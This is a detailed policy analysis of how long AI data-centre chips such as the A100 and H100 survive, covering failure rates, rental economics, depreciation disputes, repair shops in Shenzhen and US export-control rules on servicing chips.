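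All of these reports go back to a single post on X by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor. Goedecke thinks the quotation probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. In the post, the architect says "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", which sounds like an estimate rather than a figure from Google's maintenance records. Google called the comments inaccurate and said they did not match its experience with Nvidia GPUs, in a statement quoted in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, a copy of a Network World article.

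The Llama 3 run provides another check on the claim. If half the chips in a fleet die within two years at a steady rate, the fleet loses 29% of its remaining chips each year. At that rate, about 800 of the run's 16,384 chips would have died in 54 days, but Meta recorded only 220 processor and memory faults of any kind, many of them surely repairable. This rules out a high death rate from the start, but not a sudden wave of failures in the second or third year, because the H100s were still fairly new.

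Older fleets are a better test of that. Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were 100% utilised. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said in early 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports both statements and suggests that the executives may be trying to calm investors. Goedecke also cites Titan's successor, Summit. It ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and he found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set.

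These statements refute the strong version of the claim, that heavy use breaks data-centre chips within three years. If it were true, neither Google nor Amazon would have a working fleet of that age unless it had replaced nearly every chip. But none of the statements includes a survival rate. Google's remaining old TPUs could all be busy even if half of the original number had broken, and Amazon could keep every A100 server in service while replacing individual GPUs.

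Nvidia benefits if buyers believe that its chips last, while investors who bet against AI companies gain if the market believes the opposite. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have lengthened the official useful life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. A company that spreads the cost of a server over six years instead of three books half as much expense each year, so its reported profits rise. If the chips failed after two years, much of those reported profits would not be real. The investor Michael Burry has accused Nvidia of relying on inflated depreciation schedules that make data centres look more profitable than they are, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo rebutting him.

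The accounting dispute also confuses how long a chip works with how long it is worth running, since a chip can become too expensive to run long before it breaks. A coalition trying to deny computing power needs to know how fast chips break, and the evidence suggests that they last a long time. For the first few years, a permanent loss of 1% to 5% of chips a year fits the data best, with 9% as a cautious upper figure. Nobody has good data on modern AI chips after about the fifth year, when losses could be well above 9% a year.

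### Why large training runs suffer first

Failing chips can hurt a holdout long before half of them are gone. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs each handle part of the work and exchange results every few seconds. If one stops, the others have to wait. Engineers therefore periodically save the model's state as a checkpoint. After a failure, they swap out the broken server, reload the last checkpoint on all the machines and repeat the work done since it was saved.

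If each server fails *f* times a day on average and a job uses *N* servers, the average time between failures is 1/(*Nf*) days. Kokolis and colleagues found that this formula fits the records of Meta's research clusters well. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. They projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had unexpected interruptions somewhat less often, every 3.1 hours.

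They also give an approximate formula for the share of time that a long run spends on useful work:

useful share ≈ [1 − *Nf*(*u* + *c*/2)] / (1 + *w*/*c*)

Here *u* is the time to restart, *c* the time between checkpoints and *w* the time to save one. The *c*/2 term is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes more time, and the best interval is roughly the square root of 2*w*/(*Nf*).

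The table applies the formula to the larger research cluster's failure rate and to twice that rate, assuming that saving and restarting take five minutes each.

| Size of job | 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days | 13 failures per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 server (8 GPUs) | 99.3% useful | 99.1% useful |
| 2,048 servers (16,384 GPUs) | 70% useful | 57% useful |

Doubling the failure rate cuts the large run's output by nearly a fifth but has almost no effect on the single server's. Running a finished model is closer to the single-server case, because each copy of the model needs only one server or a small group, and if a copy fails, the operator sends its users to another. A data centre that has lost 10% of its chips can serve about 10% fewer users, and the remaining users notice little difference.

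Good engineering can offset much of the effect of chip failures on training. Meta kept the Llama 3 run productive more than 90% of the time by saving and restarting faster, and the later job with 32,000 GPUs reached 95% to 97%. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time is useful. (Their rate for the smaller job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes, and they don't explain the difference.) Their solution is to split the cluster into groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training, which raises the useful share to 80%.

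Every method needs spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that a developer training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs had hardware trouble almost every week and kept four spare servers ready for the sixty in use. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a training job on 800 GPUs needed 160 spares when recovery took 40 minutes and about 40 when recovery took five minutes.

After a cut-off, a holdout has to take spares for failed chips from a stock that no longer grows. As its chips age and fail more often, it must either set more of them aside or train on fewer at a time. Its largest possible training run would therefore shrink faster than its chip count, but it could still rent out almost every working chip to customers who only want to run finished models.

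## When does a working chip stop being worth running?

A chip's economic life is the time for which running it is worth more to its owner than the power, space and labour it uses. An owner may retire a working chip that fails either of two tests. A chip fails the shutdown test if it brings in less than it costs to run, so switching it off saves money even if nothing replaces it. A chip that still makes a profit fails the replacement test if a newer one on the same power supply would make more, even after the owner has paid for the newer one. What the owner paid for the old chip affects neither test, because that money is already spent.

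After a supply cut-off, the shutdown test still applies, but a holdout can no longer replace its chips. The speed at which American cloud companies replace theirs is therefore a poor guide to how long a holdout would keep its own.

### What an H100 costs to run

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Adding the chip's share of the server, the network and the building's cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.5 kilowatts. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, cites an estimate that Microsoft pays around $100 per megawatt-hour for electricity, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity for one H100 costs 15 cents an hour. The costs of space, staff and repairs vary a lot between sites, but if we assume they add 35 cents an hour, the total is 50 cents.

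On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is almost six times the running cost, so the rent would have to fall by 83% before the owner saved money by switching the chip off. A chip rented only half the time would still earn about three times what it cost to run.

The replacement test is harder to pass. The B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $9.52 an hour on the same day and uses about 2.1 kilowatts, including cooling. The table uses an assumed cost of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, spread over five years of continuous use.

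| Per hour | H100 already owned | New B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.95 | $9.52 |
| Purchase | already paid | $1.14 |
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.21 |
| Space, staff and repairs (assumed) | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Profit | $2.45 | $7.82 |
| Profit per kilowatt | $1.63 | $3.72 |

An owner with spare power would run both H100s and B200s. If the site has no spare power, the owner should replace the H100s with B200s, which earn more than twice as much per kilowatt, and sell the H100s to someone with unused data center capacity.

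In practice many owners can't make the swap. Nvidia had a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The building can also be an obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, a server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts and needs only air cooling, while Nvidia's large Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Halls built for about 20 kilowatts per rack can't take those racks without a rebuild, though they can still take some new chips, because Nvidia also sells Blackwells in smaller air-cooled servers. Tom's Hardware concludes that owners keep their A100s because the alternative is an empty hall. A holdout's data centres would be in much the same position after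 a cut-off.

### After a cut-off

The right-hand column of the table doesn't apply to an owner who cannot buy a B200. For that owner, an H100 is worth running as long as it makes any profit, and it makes $2.45 an hour.

Demand for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, depends on whether buyers can get something better. Recorded sales fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP, because customers who could get Blackwells preferred them. But Chinese buyers, who could not legally import Blackwells, had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, at around $27,000 each. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Buyers who will pay $27,000 for a Hopper chip when they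 can't get anything better are unlikely to discard the ones they have.

An H100 remains profitable to run even when electricity is expensive. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, four times the price in the example, it costs 95 cents an hour to run, a third of the November rent. Electricity would have to reach $1.73 per kilowatt-hour to eliminate the profit.

A shortage of electricity is more serious, because the owner then has to switch off some chips regardless of what they earn, starting with the least efficient. An A100 does about a third of an H100's work on two-thirds of the power. Suppose the hypothetical holdout's 100,000 chips are half A100s and half H100s, which together draw 125 megawatts, and the grid operator cuts that supply by a fifth. The holdout could cover the cut by switching off 25,000 A100s, losing only an eighth of its computing power, and could switch them back on when the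 power returned.

A holdout with its own chip industry, mainly China, could apply the replacement test again using domestic chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger work out at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e before cooling, compared with about 1.3 for a server full of real H100s and around 2.5 for A100s. A Chinese operator short of power would therefore lose computing power by replacing H100s with Huawei's chips, and would gain a little by replacing A100s. Domestic chips are also scarce. IFP estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026, so it makes more sense to run domestic chips alongside Nvidia chips than to replace Nvidia chips with them.

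Cheap computing power abroad is a bigger threat to old chips than any of these. Suppose the shortage ends and competition pushes the B200's rent down to its full cost, which is $1.70 an hour in the table. How much an H100 could then charge depends on how much more work a B200 does:

- Going by rated speed, a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much as an H100. The H100's work would be worth 68 cents an hour, and it would stay on.
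- NVIDIA (2025) claims that Blackwell delivers ten times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. Since a B200 also uses more power, that makes it about 14 times as productive per chip. The H100's work would be worth 12 cents an hour, less than its electricity.

So a holdout's chips could become uncompetitive even if their owners have nothing to replace them with. Customers free to rent abroad would leave, and the rest would be those with a reason to pay more, such as government agencies, companies that must keep their data in the country, and people who want to avoid customer screening. This would be a problem for a coalition, which cares most about the last group.

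### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia's shares, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so inflating their profits. He argued that they did this by assuming chips stay useful for five or six years, even though Nvidia releases a new design roughly every year.

Amazon and Meta have changed their estimates of how long their servers will last in opposite directions, as Patrick Feeley describes in an essay on Meta's spending. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That month, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. The new estimates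 are only half a year apart, and both are well above the two or three years that the pessimists expect, though Feeley treats them as opposite conclusions about similar equipment.

The pessimists make a good case that a chip can lose much of its value while it still works. DSHR (2025), a technology blog, takes up Paul Butler's argument about Bitcoin mining machines. A mining machine competes for a limited reward, and its share shrinks as faster machines join, so it earns most of its money early. Straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost in equal yearly amounts, then overstates what an older machine is worth. If AI chips behave the same way, lenders who accept them as security could face large losses. DSHR mentions a rumour that the Australian bank Macquarie was lending on the assumption of a seven-year life, and Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time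 falls by 70% to 80% in two years.

However, a machine that has lost most of its value can still be worth running. Bitcoin miners leave an old machine on as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. By the same rule, an H100 would still be worth running if its rent fell 80% from the November level, because it would earn 59 cents an hour, slightly more than the 50 cents it costs to run.

Even if Burry is right about the accounts, then, that may not help a coalition much. Accountants estimate a chip's useful life in advance, and reaching a book value of zero doesn't stop the chip from working. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he expected Meta to keep using its GPUs for a while after they were fully depreciated. Conversely, a company can write off chips early because it can buy much better ones.

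### Rents for old chips in 2026

Rents for older AI chips rose in 2026, which suggests the chips were not quickly becoming useless. The H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by the summer, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used another provider's data and found a 35% rise between January and October. The firm also found that the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, and that every model it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule would predict, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

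These figures are less exact than they look. As a16z's *Charts of the Week* acknowledged in late 2025, rental terms are hard to compare, because the price depends on how many chips a customer wants, when and for how long. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports. The rise wasn't steady either. H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before they recovered, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). (The same article gives the range of 9% to 143% as rises since January, probably by mistake.)

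Contracts provide similar evidence, though only the sellers have described them. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, announced in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. It did not disclose the price or the number of chips. The chips may be considerably less than nine years old in 2029, because Nvidia was still selling A100s in large numbers in 2022. Tom's Hardware's headline describes them as profitable "nine years after deployment", but it counts from the model's launch in 2020.

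CoreWeave also raised its prices by about 25% in July. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said older chips were renting at or above their prices from years ago, but its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, compared current prices only with those of about a year ago. Agrawal also said a very limited part of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so the company has not yet had to find new customers for most of its old chips. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy its chips, and it pays less interest if lenders believe the chips will hold their value.

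Other sellers report even larger increases. IREN, which also rents out chips, said in November that it had contracted H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the same month that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer.

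Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the boldest claim. According to *Nvidia*, another iXBT report, he told a conference in Berlin that the working life of GPUs had turned out to be eight years or more, compared with the about four years people used to assume. He credited continuing software updates and the wide range of work the chips can do. Earlier, in March 2026, he said that cloud prices for Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere chips, which include the A100, were rising (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026).

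A year before that, Huang had said the opposite. He joked in March 2025 that you "couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwells were readily available. *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the line as a warning to investors. Both statements suited Nvidia when he made them. In 2025 he wanted customers to move to a new product, and by 2026 he had to reassure them that the products they already owned would last. The statements also conflict less than they seem to, because almost nobody outside China was buying new Hoppers by late 2025, but nearly all the installed ones were in use.

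Zuckerberg also has an interest, because Meta reports higher profits when it assumes its chips will last longer. In the October podcast he said that the value of an H100 was "higher than it was last year". But he was talking about chips that Meta uses itself, and the rental indices support him. The speakers' interests are a better reason to doubt the eight-year forecast than to doubt that rents rose in 2026.

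Demand seems to have grown faster than supply. Kress said the price of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell usage, had fallen by nearly 60% since May while usage climbed. An old chip can do more work when it runs more efficient models, which makes it more useful to rent. Operators are also learning to split up the work of answering a query and give older chips the parts they handle well. Hashrate Index, a blog whose publisher serves the mining and computing trade, suggests this could extend chips' useful lives from four or five years to eight or ten.

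Feeley warns that scarcity rarely lasts and that an H100 is worth far less in a glut. This is a serious objection for someone lending against H100s, but it matters less for a holdout, because a cut-off would keep chips scarce for every customer who could not rent elsewhere. The 2026 market may be the closest thing to a trial of a cut-off. Owners could not get all the new chips they wanted, and they kept their old ones running.

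### What newer chips do better

Old chips that are profitable to run may not be suitable for training a leading model. The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications and use peak speeds. Speed per watt counts only the power the chip itself draws.

| Chip | Memory | 16-bit operations per second, per watt | Smallest floating-point format | Link speed inside a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
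| A100 (2020) | 40 or 80 GB | 0.8 trillion | 16-bit | 600 GB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 1.4 trillion | 8-bit | 900 GB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 2.3 trillion | 4-bit | 1,800 GB/s |

Chips' performance per watt on the same arithmetic has nearly tripled in two generations. This affects the electricity bill and the number of chips a site can power, but old chips can still do all the work they did before.

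Number formats account for much of the rest of the gap. A model is a very large set of numbers, and a chip that stores each in 8 bits instead of 16 can do roughly twice as many calculations per second and fit twice as many numbers in memory. The A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it can hold a model in compressed 8-bit form and convert the numbers as it goes, or train in 16 bits, the format Meta used for Llama 3. Both options again take more time and electricity.

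Memory matters most for running large models. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least 13 H100s, so it must be split across two servers, which exchange data much more slowly than chips inside one server. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them in a single server can hold the model. In late November 2026 the H200 rented for $6.88 an hour, more than twice the H100's price. Some of that difference may come from a volatile market (the H200's price had jumped 14.7% in a week), but customers clearly pay a lot for memory.

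Only slow links between chips can rule a chip out of frontier training altogether. Chips training a model together need each other's results, and with slow links they spend most of their time waiting for them. Gaming and workstation cards without fast links are therefore impractical for frontier training, however many a holdout owns. A100s and H100s have links good enough for very large runs, and even deliberately slowed links can be enough. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slowed links that Nvidia made for China.

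AI companies also take time to release frontier models trained on new chips. Microsoft had its first large Blackwell rack running in October 2024, but Lockwood finds that OpenAI did not release a model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025 at the earliest. Until then, OpenAI's newest models still came from older chips.

What eventually shuts old chips out is the growing size of the training runs. Llama 3's largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and IFP puts the growth in computing power for frontier training at about five times a year. Two years of that growth gives roughly 10^27 operations for a run in 2026. If 100,000 chips work at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about what Meta achieved, the time needed is 10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × the speed of one chip):

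| 100,000 chips of one kind | Time for a run of 10^27 operations | Electricity at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.5 years | $220 million |
| H100 | 9.6 months | $105 million |
| B200 | 4.2 months | $65 million |

A government or a large company could afford the electricity in every case, but the training could take too long. Few developers would start a run that takes two and a half years, because the model would be out of date before it was finished, so A100s in these numbers are already too slow for the frontier. H100s are still fast enough, and training in 8 bits could shorten their run to as little as five months. That assumes the holdout can use all its chips to train one model, with none broken or rented out. If the frontier grows fivefold again in 2027, the same H100s would need four years in 16 bits to match it, but they could still repeat the 2026 run in under ten months.

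## Can a supplier shorten chip lives by withholding parts and repair?

Owners have good reason to keep old chips running after a cut-off, so a coalition that wants the installed stock to shrink faster must prevent repairs. It can refuse to sell replacement parts or repair chips, and it can forbid its companies to send technicians. The effect depends on which parts owners can buy elsewhere and how many faults local workshops can fix without the manufacturer.

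### What a cluster needs to keep running

In Nvidia's most common design, eight GPU modules clamp onto a baseboard, which also carries the switch chips that link them. The baseboard sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory, drives, power supplies and fans. Cables or optical links connect the server to the rest of the cluster through network switches.

| Part | Who makes it | What a holdout could do without coalition supplies |
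|---|---|---|
| GPU module, including its high-bandwidth memory | Nvidia | Repair, salvage or smuggle |
| Baseboard and its switch chips | Nvidia | Repair, salvage or smuggle |
| InfiniBand switches (a fast network for clusters) | In practice, Nvidia | Salvage, or change to Ethernet |
| Ethernet switches | Several companies, some Chinese | Buy |
| Optical links | Many companies, several of the largest Chinese | Buy |
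| Ordinary server processors | Mainly Intel and AMD | Buy through dealers or second-hand |
| Main memory and drives | Several companies, some Chinese | Buy |
| Power supplies and fans | Many companies | Buy |
| Liquid cooling | Many companies, though some parts must fit one board exactly | Buy or copy |

Only the first two rows give the supplier a real monopoly. InfiniBand would be a third if it had no substitute, but Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet, so losing InfiniBand would not necessarily end large training runs. The ordinary goods go into computers of every kind, so a coalition could deny them to a holdout only by blocking most of the holdout's trade in computer hardware. Even that would probably fail if China stayed outside the coalition.

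But parts with a monopoly supplier do break, as they did in Meta's training runs. A holdout would have to deal with those faults itself, even if it could buy all the fans and cables it wanted.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Chinese owners of restricted Nvidia chips already have to maintain them without Nvidia's help. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies offered to fix advanced Nvidia chips (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, July 2025). The two firms worked mostly on H100s, along with A100s and other models.

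One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. The work went so well that its owners started a separate company, which says it repairs up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800). The new company has a test room with space for 256 servers, where it can run chips in conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It says it can repair 200 a month, and it charges about a tenth of the chip's original price.

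These prices are low compared with the cost of a new chip. An H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market at the time, according to Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. Even if a workshop charged $2,800 for every attempt, repair would cost the owner less than buying a new chip as long as one attempt in sixteen succeeded. At the November 2026 rent, a repaired H100 would earn back the $2,800 in about seven weeks.

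The firms test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists likely faults, though the list is partly guesswork. The ones that are easy to fix include dried-out thermal paste and bent or oxidised connector pins. Cracked solder under the chip and failures in its power circuits are harder, but a skilled workshop can often fix them. A chip can't be repaired if its processor has cracked or if its interposer, the layer that joins the processor to its memory, has come apart. Tom's Hardware says these faults are relatively rare.

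Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The company has an interest in saying so, because it wants customers to buy through official channels and Washington to believe that smuggling achieves little. The economic claim is hard to believe when owners are paying for hundreds of repairs a month. The technical claim could be true for very large training runs, where one unreliable chip can delay thousands of others.

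#### Could the workshops keep up?

Together, the two firms claim they can repair 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. The hypothetical holdout with 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 faults a year if its chips failed as often as those in the Llama 3 run, so two such firms could almost keep up with its repairs.

China's stock is larger. Chinese buyers took perhaps 118,000 of the A100s that Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2022, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in another 140,000 chips in 2024. At 9% a year, those 258,000 chips would produce about 23,000 faults, nearly three times what the two firms could repair. If each of the other ten companies could repair 200 chips a month, all twelve together could repair 32,000 a year. That would be enough, but the smuggling estimate is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out several other kinds of restricted chip.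 The two firms' figures are also their own claims of maximum capacity.

Reuters' sources said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If those are average times and chips fail at a steady rate, between 18% and 39% of them would need repair each year, far more than in Meta's fleet. The sources probably overestimate how often chips fail, because repairers see the chips that break but don't know how many others of the same age are still running. But some of the difference may be real, because many of these chips had run around the clock for years in data centres that may have been less careful than Meta's.

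### From faults to permanent losses

A fault removes a chip from the stock only if nobody can repair it, which gives a simple formula:

permanent loss rate = failure rate × (1 − share repaired)

If 9% of chips fail each year and 70% of faults are repaired, the permanent loss rate is 9% × 0.3 = 2.7% a year. The half-life is then ln 0.5 / ln 0.973, or about 25 years. The table keeps the failure rate at 9% and varies the share repaired.

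| Share of faults repaired | Permanent loss per year | Half-life | Left of 100,000 chips after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 7 years | 75,400 |
| 30% | 6.3% | 11 years | 82,300 |
| 70% | 2.7% | 25 years | 92,100 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 77 years | 97,300 |

The top row shows the most a coalition could achieve by banning parts and repair at this failure rate. After three years, a holdout that repairs none of its faults has lost 16,700 more chips than one that repairs 70% of them. In the first section's example, ending deliveries left the holdout with 114,000 fewer chips over the same period. Refusing parts and repair therefore adds about a seventh to the effect of refusing new chips if the ban works perfectly, and less if it doesn't.

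The 70% success rate is an assumption, since neither of the Shenzhen firms gave Reuters a figure, and it may be too high. Memory accounted for three-quarters of the processor and memory faults in Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs. High-bandwidth memory sits inside the same package as the processor, and replacing one stack takes equipment closer to a chip factory's than a repair shop's. Many memory faults clear after a reset, though, and the formula counts those as repaired. If the workshops couldn't fix the memory faults that a reset doesn't clear, the rate might be nearer 30%.

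The failure rate could also be higher than 9%, especially in an old fleet. If 18% of chips failed each year, the lower figure implied by Reuters' sources, and workshops repaired 70% of them, the permanent loss rate would be 5.4% and the stock would halve in about 12 years. A ban on repairs would then matter much more. If it stopped all repairs, the loss rate would rise to 18% and the stock would halve in three and a half years.

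Repair also takes time, but the loss is small. If a chip spends two months away for each fault and 9% of chips fail each year, 1.5% of the stock is out of use at any moment. A holdout wouldn't need its own workshops, because a GPU module is small enough to post. Owners in the Gulf or South-East Asia could send theirs to Shenzhen, provided that China let the trade continue.

### Salvage from dead machines

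When a chip is beyond repair, its owner can still use the rest of the server. Suppose the holdout's 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, and 2.7% of them fail permanently each year. After three years, each chip has about a 92% chance of still working. The chance that all eight in a server still work is 0.92 to the eighth power, or about 52%, so nearly half of the servers would have at least one dead chip. This matters because operators usually split a large model across all eight chips.

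Technicians can solve most of this by moving working modules from some damaged servers into others. The 92,100 surviving chips fill about 11,500 servers, and the remaining 1,000 empty servers supply spare baseboards, power supplies and fans. With enough skilled labour, the holdout loses almost no computing power beyond that of the dead chips.

Salvage works as long as different machines fail from different faults. A fleet that shares parts freely shrinks as fast as its scarcest part, however many spare fans and power supplies it has. If baseboards also fail, at 2% a year, about 11,800 are left after three years, which is more than the surviving chips need. At 4% a year, only about 11,100 are left, and roughly 3,600 working chips have no baseboard to run on.

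Salvaging parts from other GPUs can fail when they all share the same weakness, as with the failing resistors in the Titan supercomputer. Boards from other GPUs of the same age would have helped little, because their resistors were ageing too. An operator denied parts and repair would have to rework such boards one by one. Resistors are at least ordinary components. If the shared weakness were in the memory or the processor, the operator would soon run out of working parts to salvage.

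A holdout could also look for parts abroad. Nvidia has sold millions of A100s and H100s, and as cloud companies retire them, many broken modules and servers will reach scrap dealers. A coalition that can barely track working chips would have even more trouble tracking broken ones.

### Do newer racks tie the owner to the vendor?

Nvidia's large Blackwell systems are harder to keep running without the supplier's help than single servers. A GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs through its own switches and copper cables at the back, so that they work almost like one machine. Each liquid-cooled board carries two GPUs and a CPU.

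Three features make the owner more dependent on the supplier. If one GPU dies and a workshop can't replace it on the board, the owner has to swap the whole board and may waste a good GPU that shares it. The rack's switches and cable assemblies come only from Nvidia and its suppliers, and a fault there can affect far more chips than a fault on an eight-chip baseboard. Liquid cooling can also damage hardware through leaks or poor coolant, which are not risks with air cooling. Tom's Hardware mentions liquid cooling in connection with cracked processors, a fault nobody can repair.

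Operators also depend less on the vendor because many companies make pumps, hoses and heat exchangers, and because a rack can keep working with some of its boards missing. The oldest of these racks have run for only about two years, so nobody yet knows how they age without the vendor's help.

A buyer who fears a cut-off can avoid much of the problem by choosing ordinary servers, which need no special rack. The methods that keep H100 servers running should also work for servers with eight B200s. Traders in China told Reuters in 2025 that one of these cost more than 3 million yuan, about $420,000. A coalition that expected trouble from a customer would do better to sell it large rack systems instead.

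### What American rules allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its rules for a broken chip depend on whether the chip was exported legally.

For lawful exports the rules are fairly generous. Licence Exception RPL lets a company ship replacement parts without applying for a licence. The conditions appear in eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the online edition of the regulations:

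- Each new part must replace one old part in equipment that someone exported lawfully, without breaking the terms of the original permission.
- The old part must go back to the supplier or the owner must destroy it.
- The new part must not improve the machine's performance.
- Nobody may ship parts for the customer to store as spares, except to refill a stock that the original export permission allowed.

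The definition of a part includes a circuit board with components mounted on it, so it appears to cover a GPU module in a server. A separate paragraph allows the replacement of whole defective machines, but not of equipment that has worn out through normal use. This exclusion could limit replacements as the chips age.

eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* closes most exceptions to advanced chips bound for China and many other countries, but in July 2026 it still listed RPL among the few that remained. Under that wording, Nvidia could replace a failed module in an H800 server that it legally sold to a Chinese company in 2023, provided the sale met all the other conditions. Reuters' statement that Nvidia can't legally repair restricted products in China therefore seems too broad, although other rules on particular customers and uses may still bar such repairs.

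The answer is much clearer for smuggled chips. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*, forbids anyone to finance, store, use or "otherwise service" an item they know was exported illegally, and no licence exception applies. The ban is broad enough to cover the Shenzhen workshops. But repairing Nvidia chips is legal in China, and American officials have little power over a small Chinese firm that needs nothing from the United States.

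So if the hypothetical holdout had bought its chips legally, American companies could keep repairing them after a cut-off unless Washington changed the rules. It could do so quickly, because BIS can suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. It can also prepare in advance, because RPL doesn't apply if the original export licence said that later replacements would need their own licence. A coalition could put that condition into every sale to an undecided country, so the buyer would know from the start that repairs depended on good relations. The ban on stocking spares would make the threat stronger, although a rich buyer could get round the ban by ordering more servers than it needed.

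#### Changes in 2026

In May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. But BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, until further notice, it did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise followed the rules to stop using or servicing their chips.

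Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), reads the guidance as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator. Whatever the guidance's exact scope, BIS could have restricted servicing to disable chips already in place and chose not to, at least for now.

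In November, BIS went further with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at about 760 H100s. According to the firm, data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence, or they would "face future export restrictions".

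The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts to serve such customers after its chips arrive may need a new authorisation for those chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

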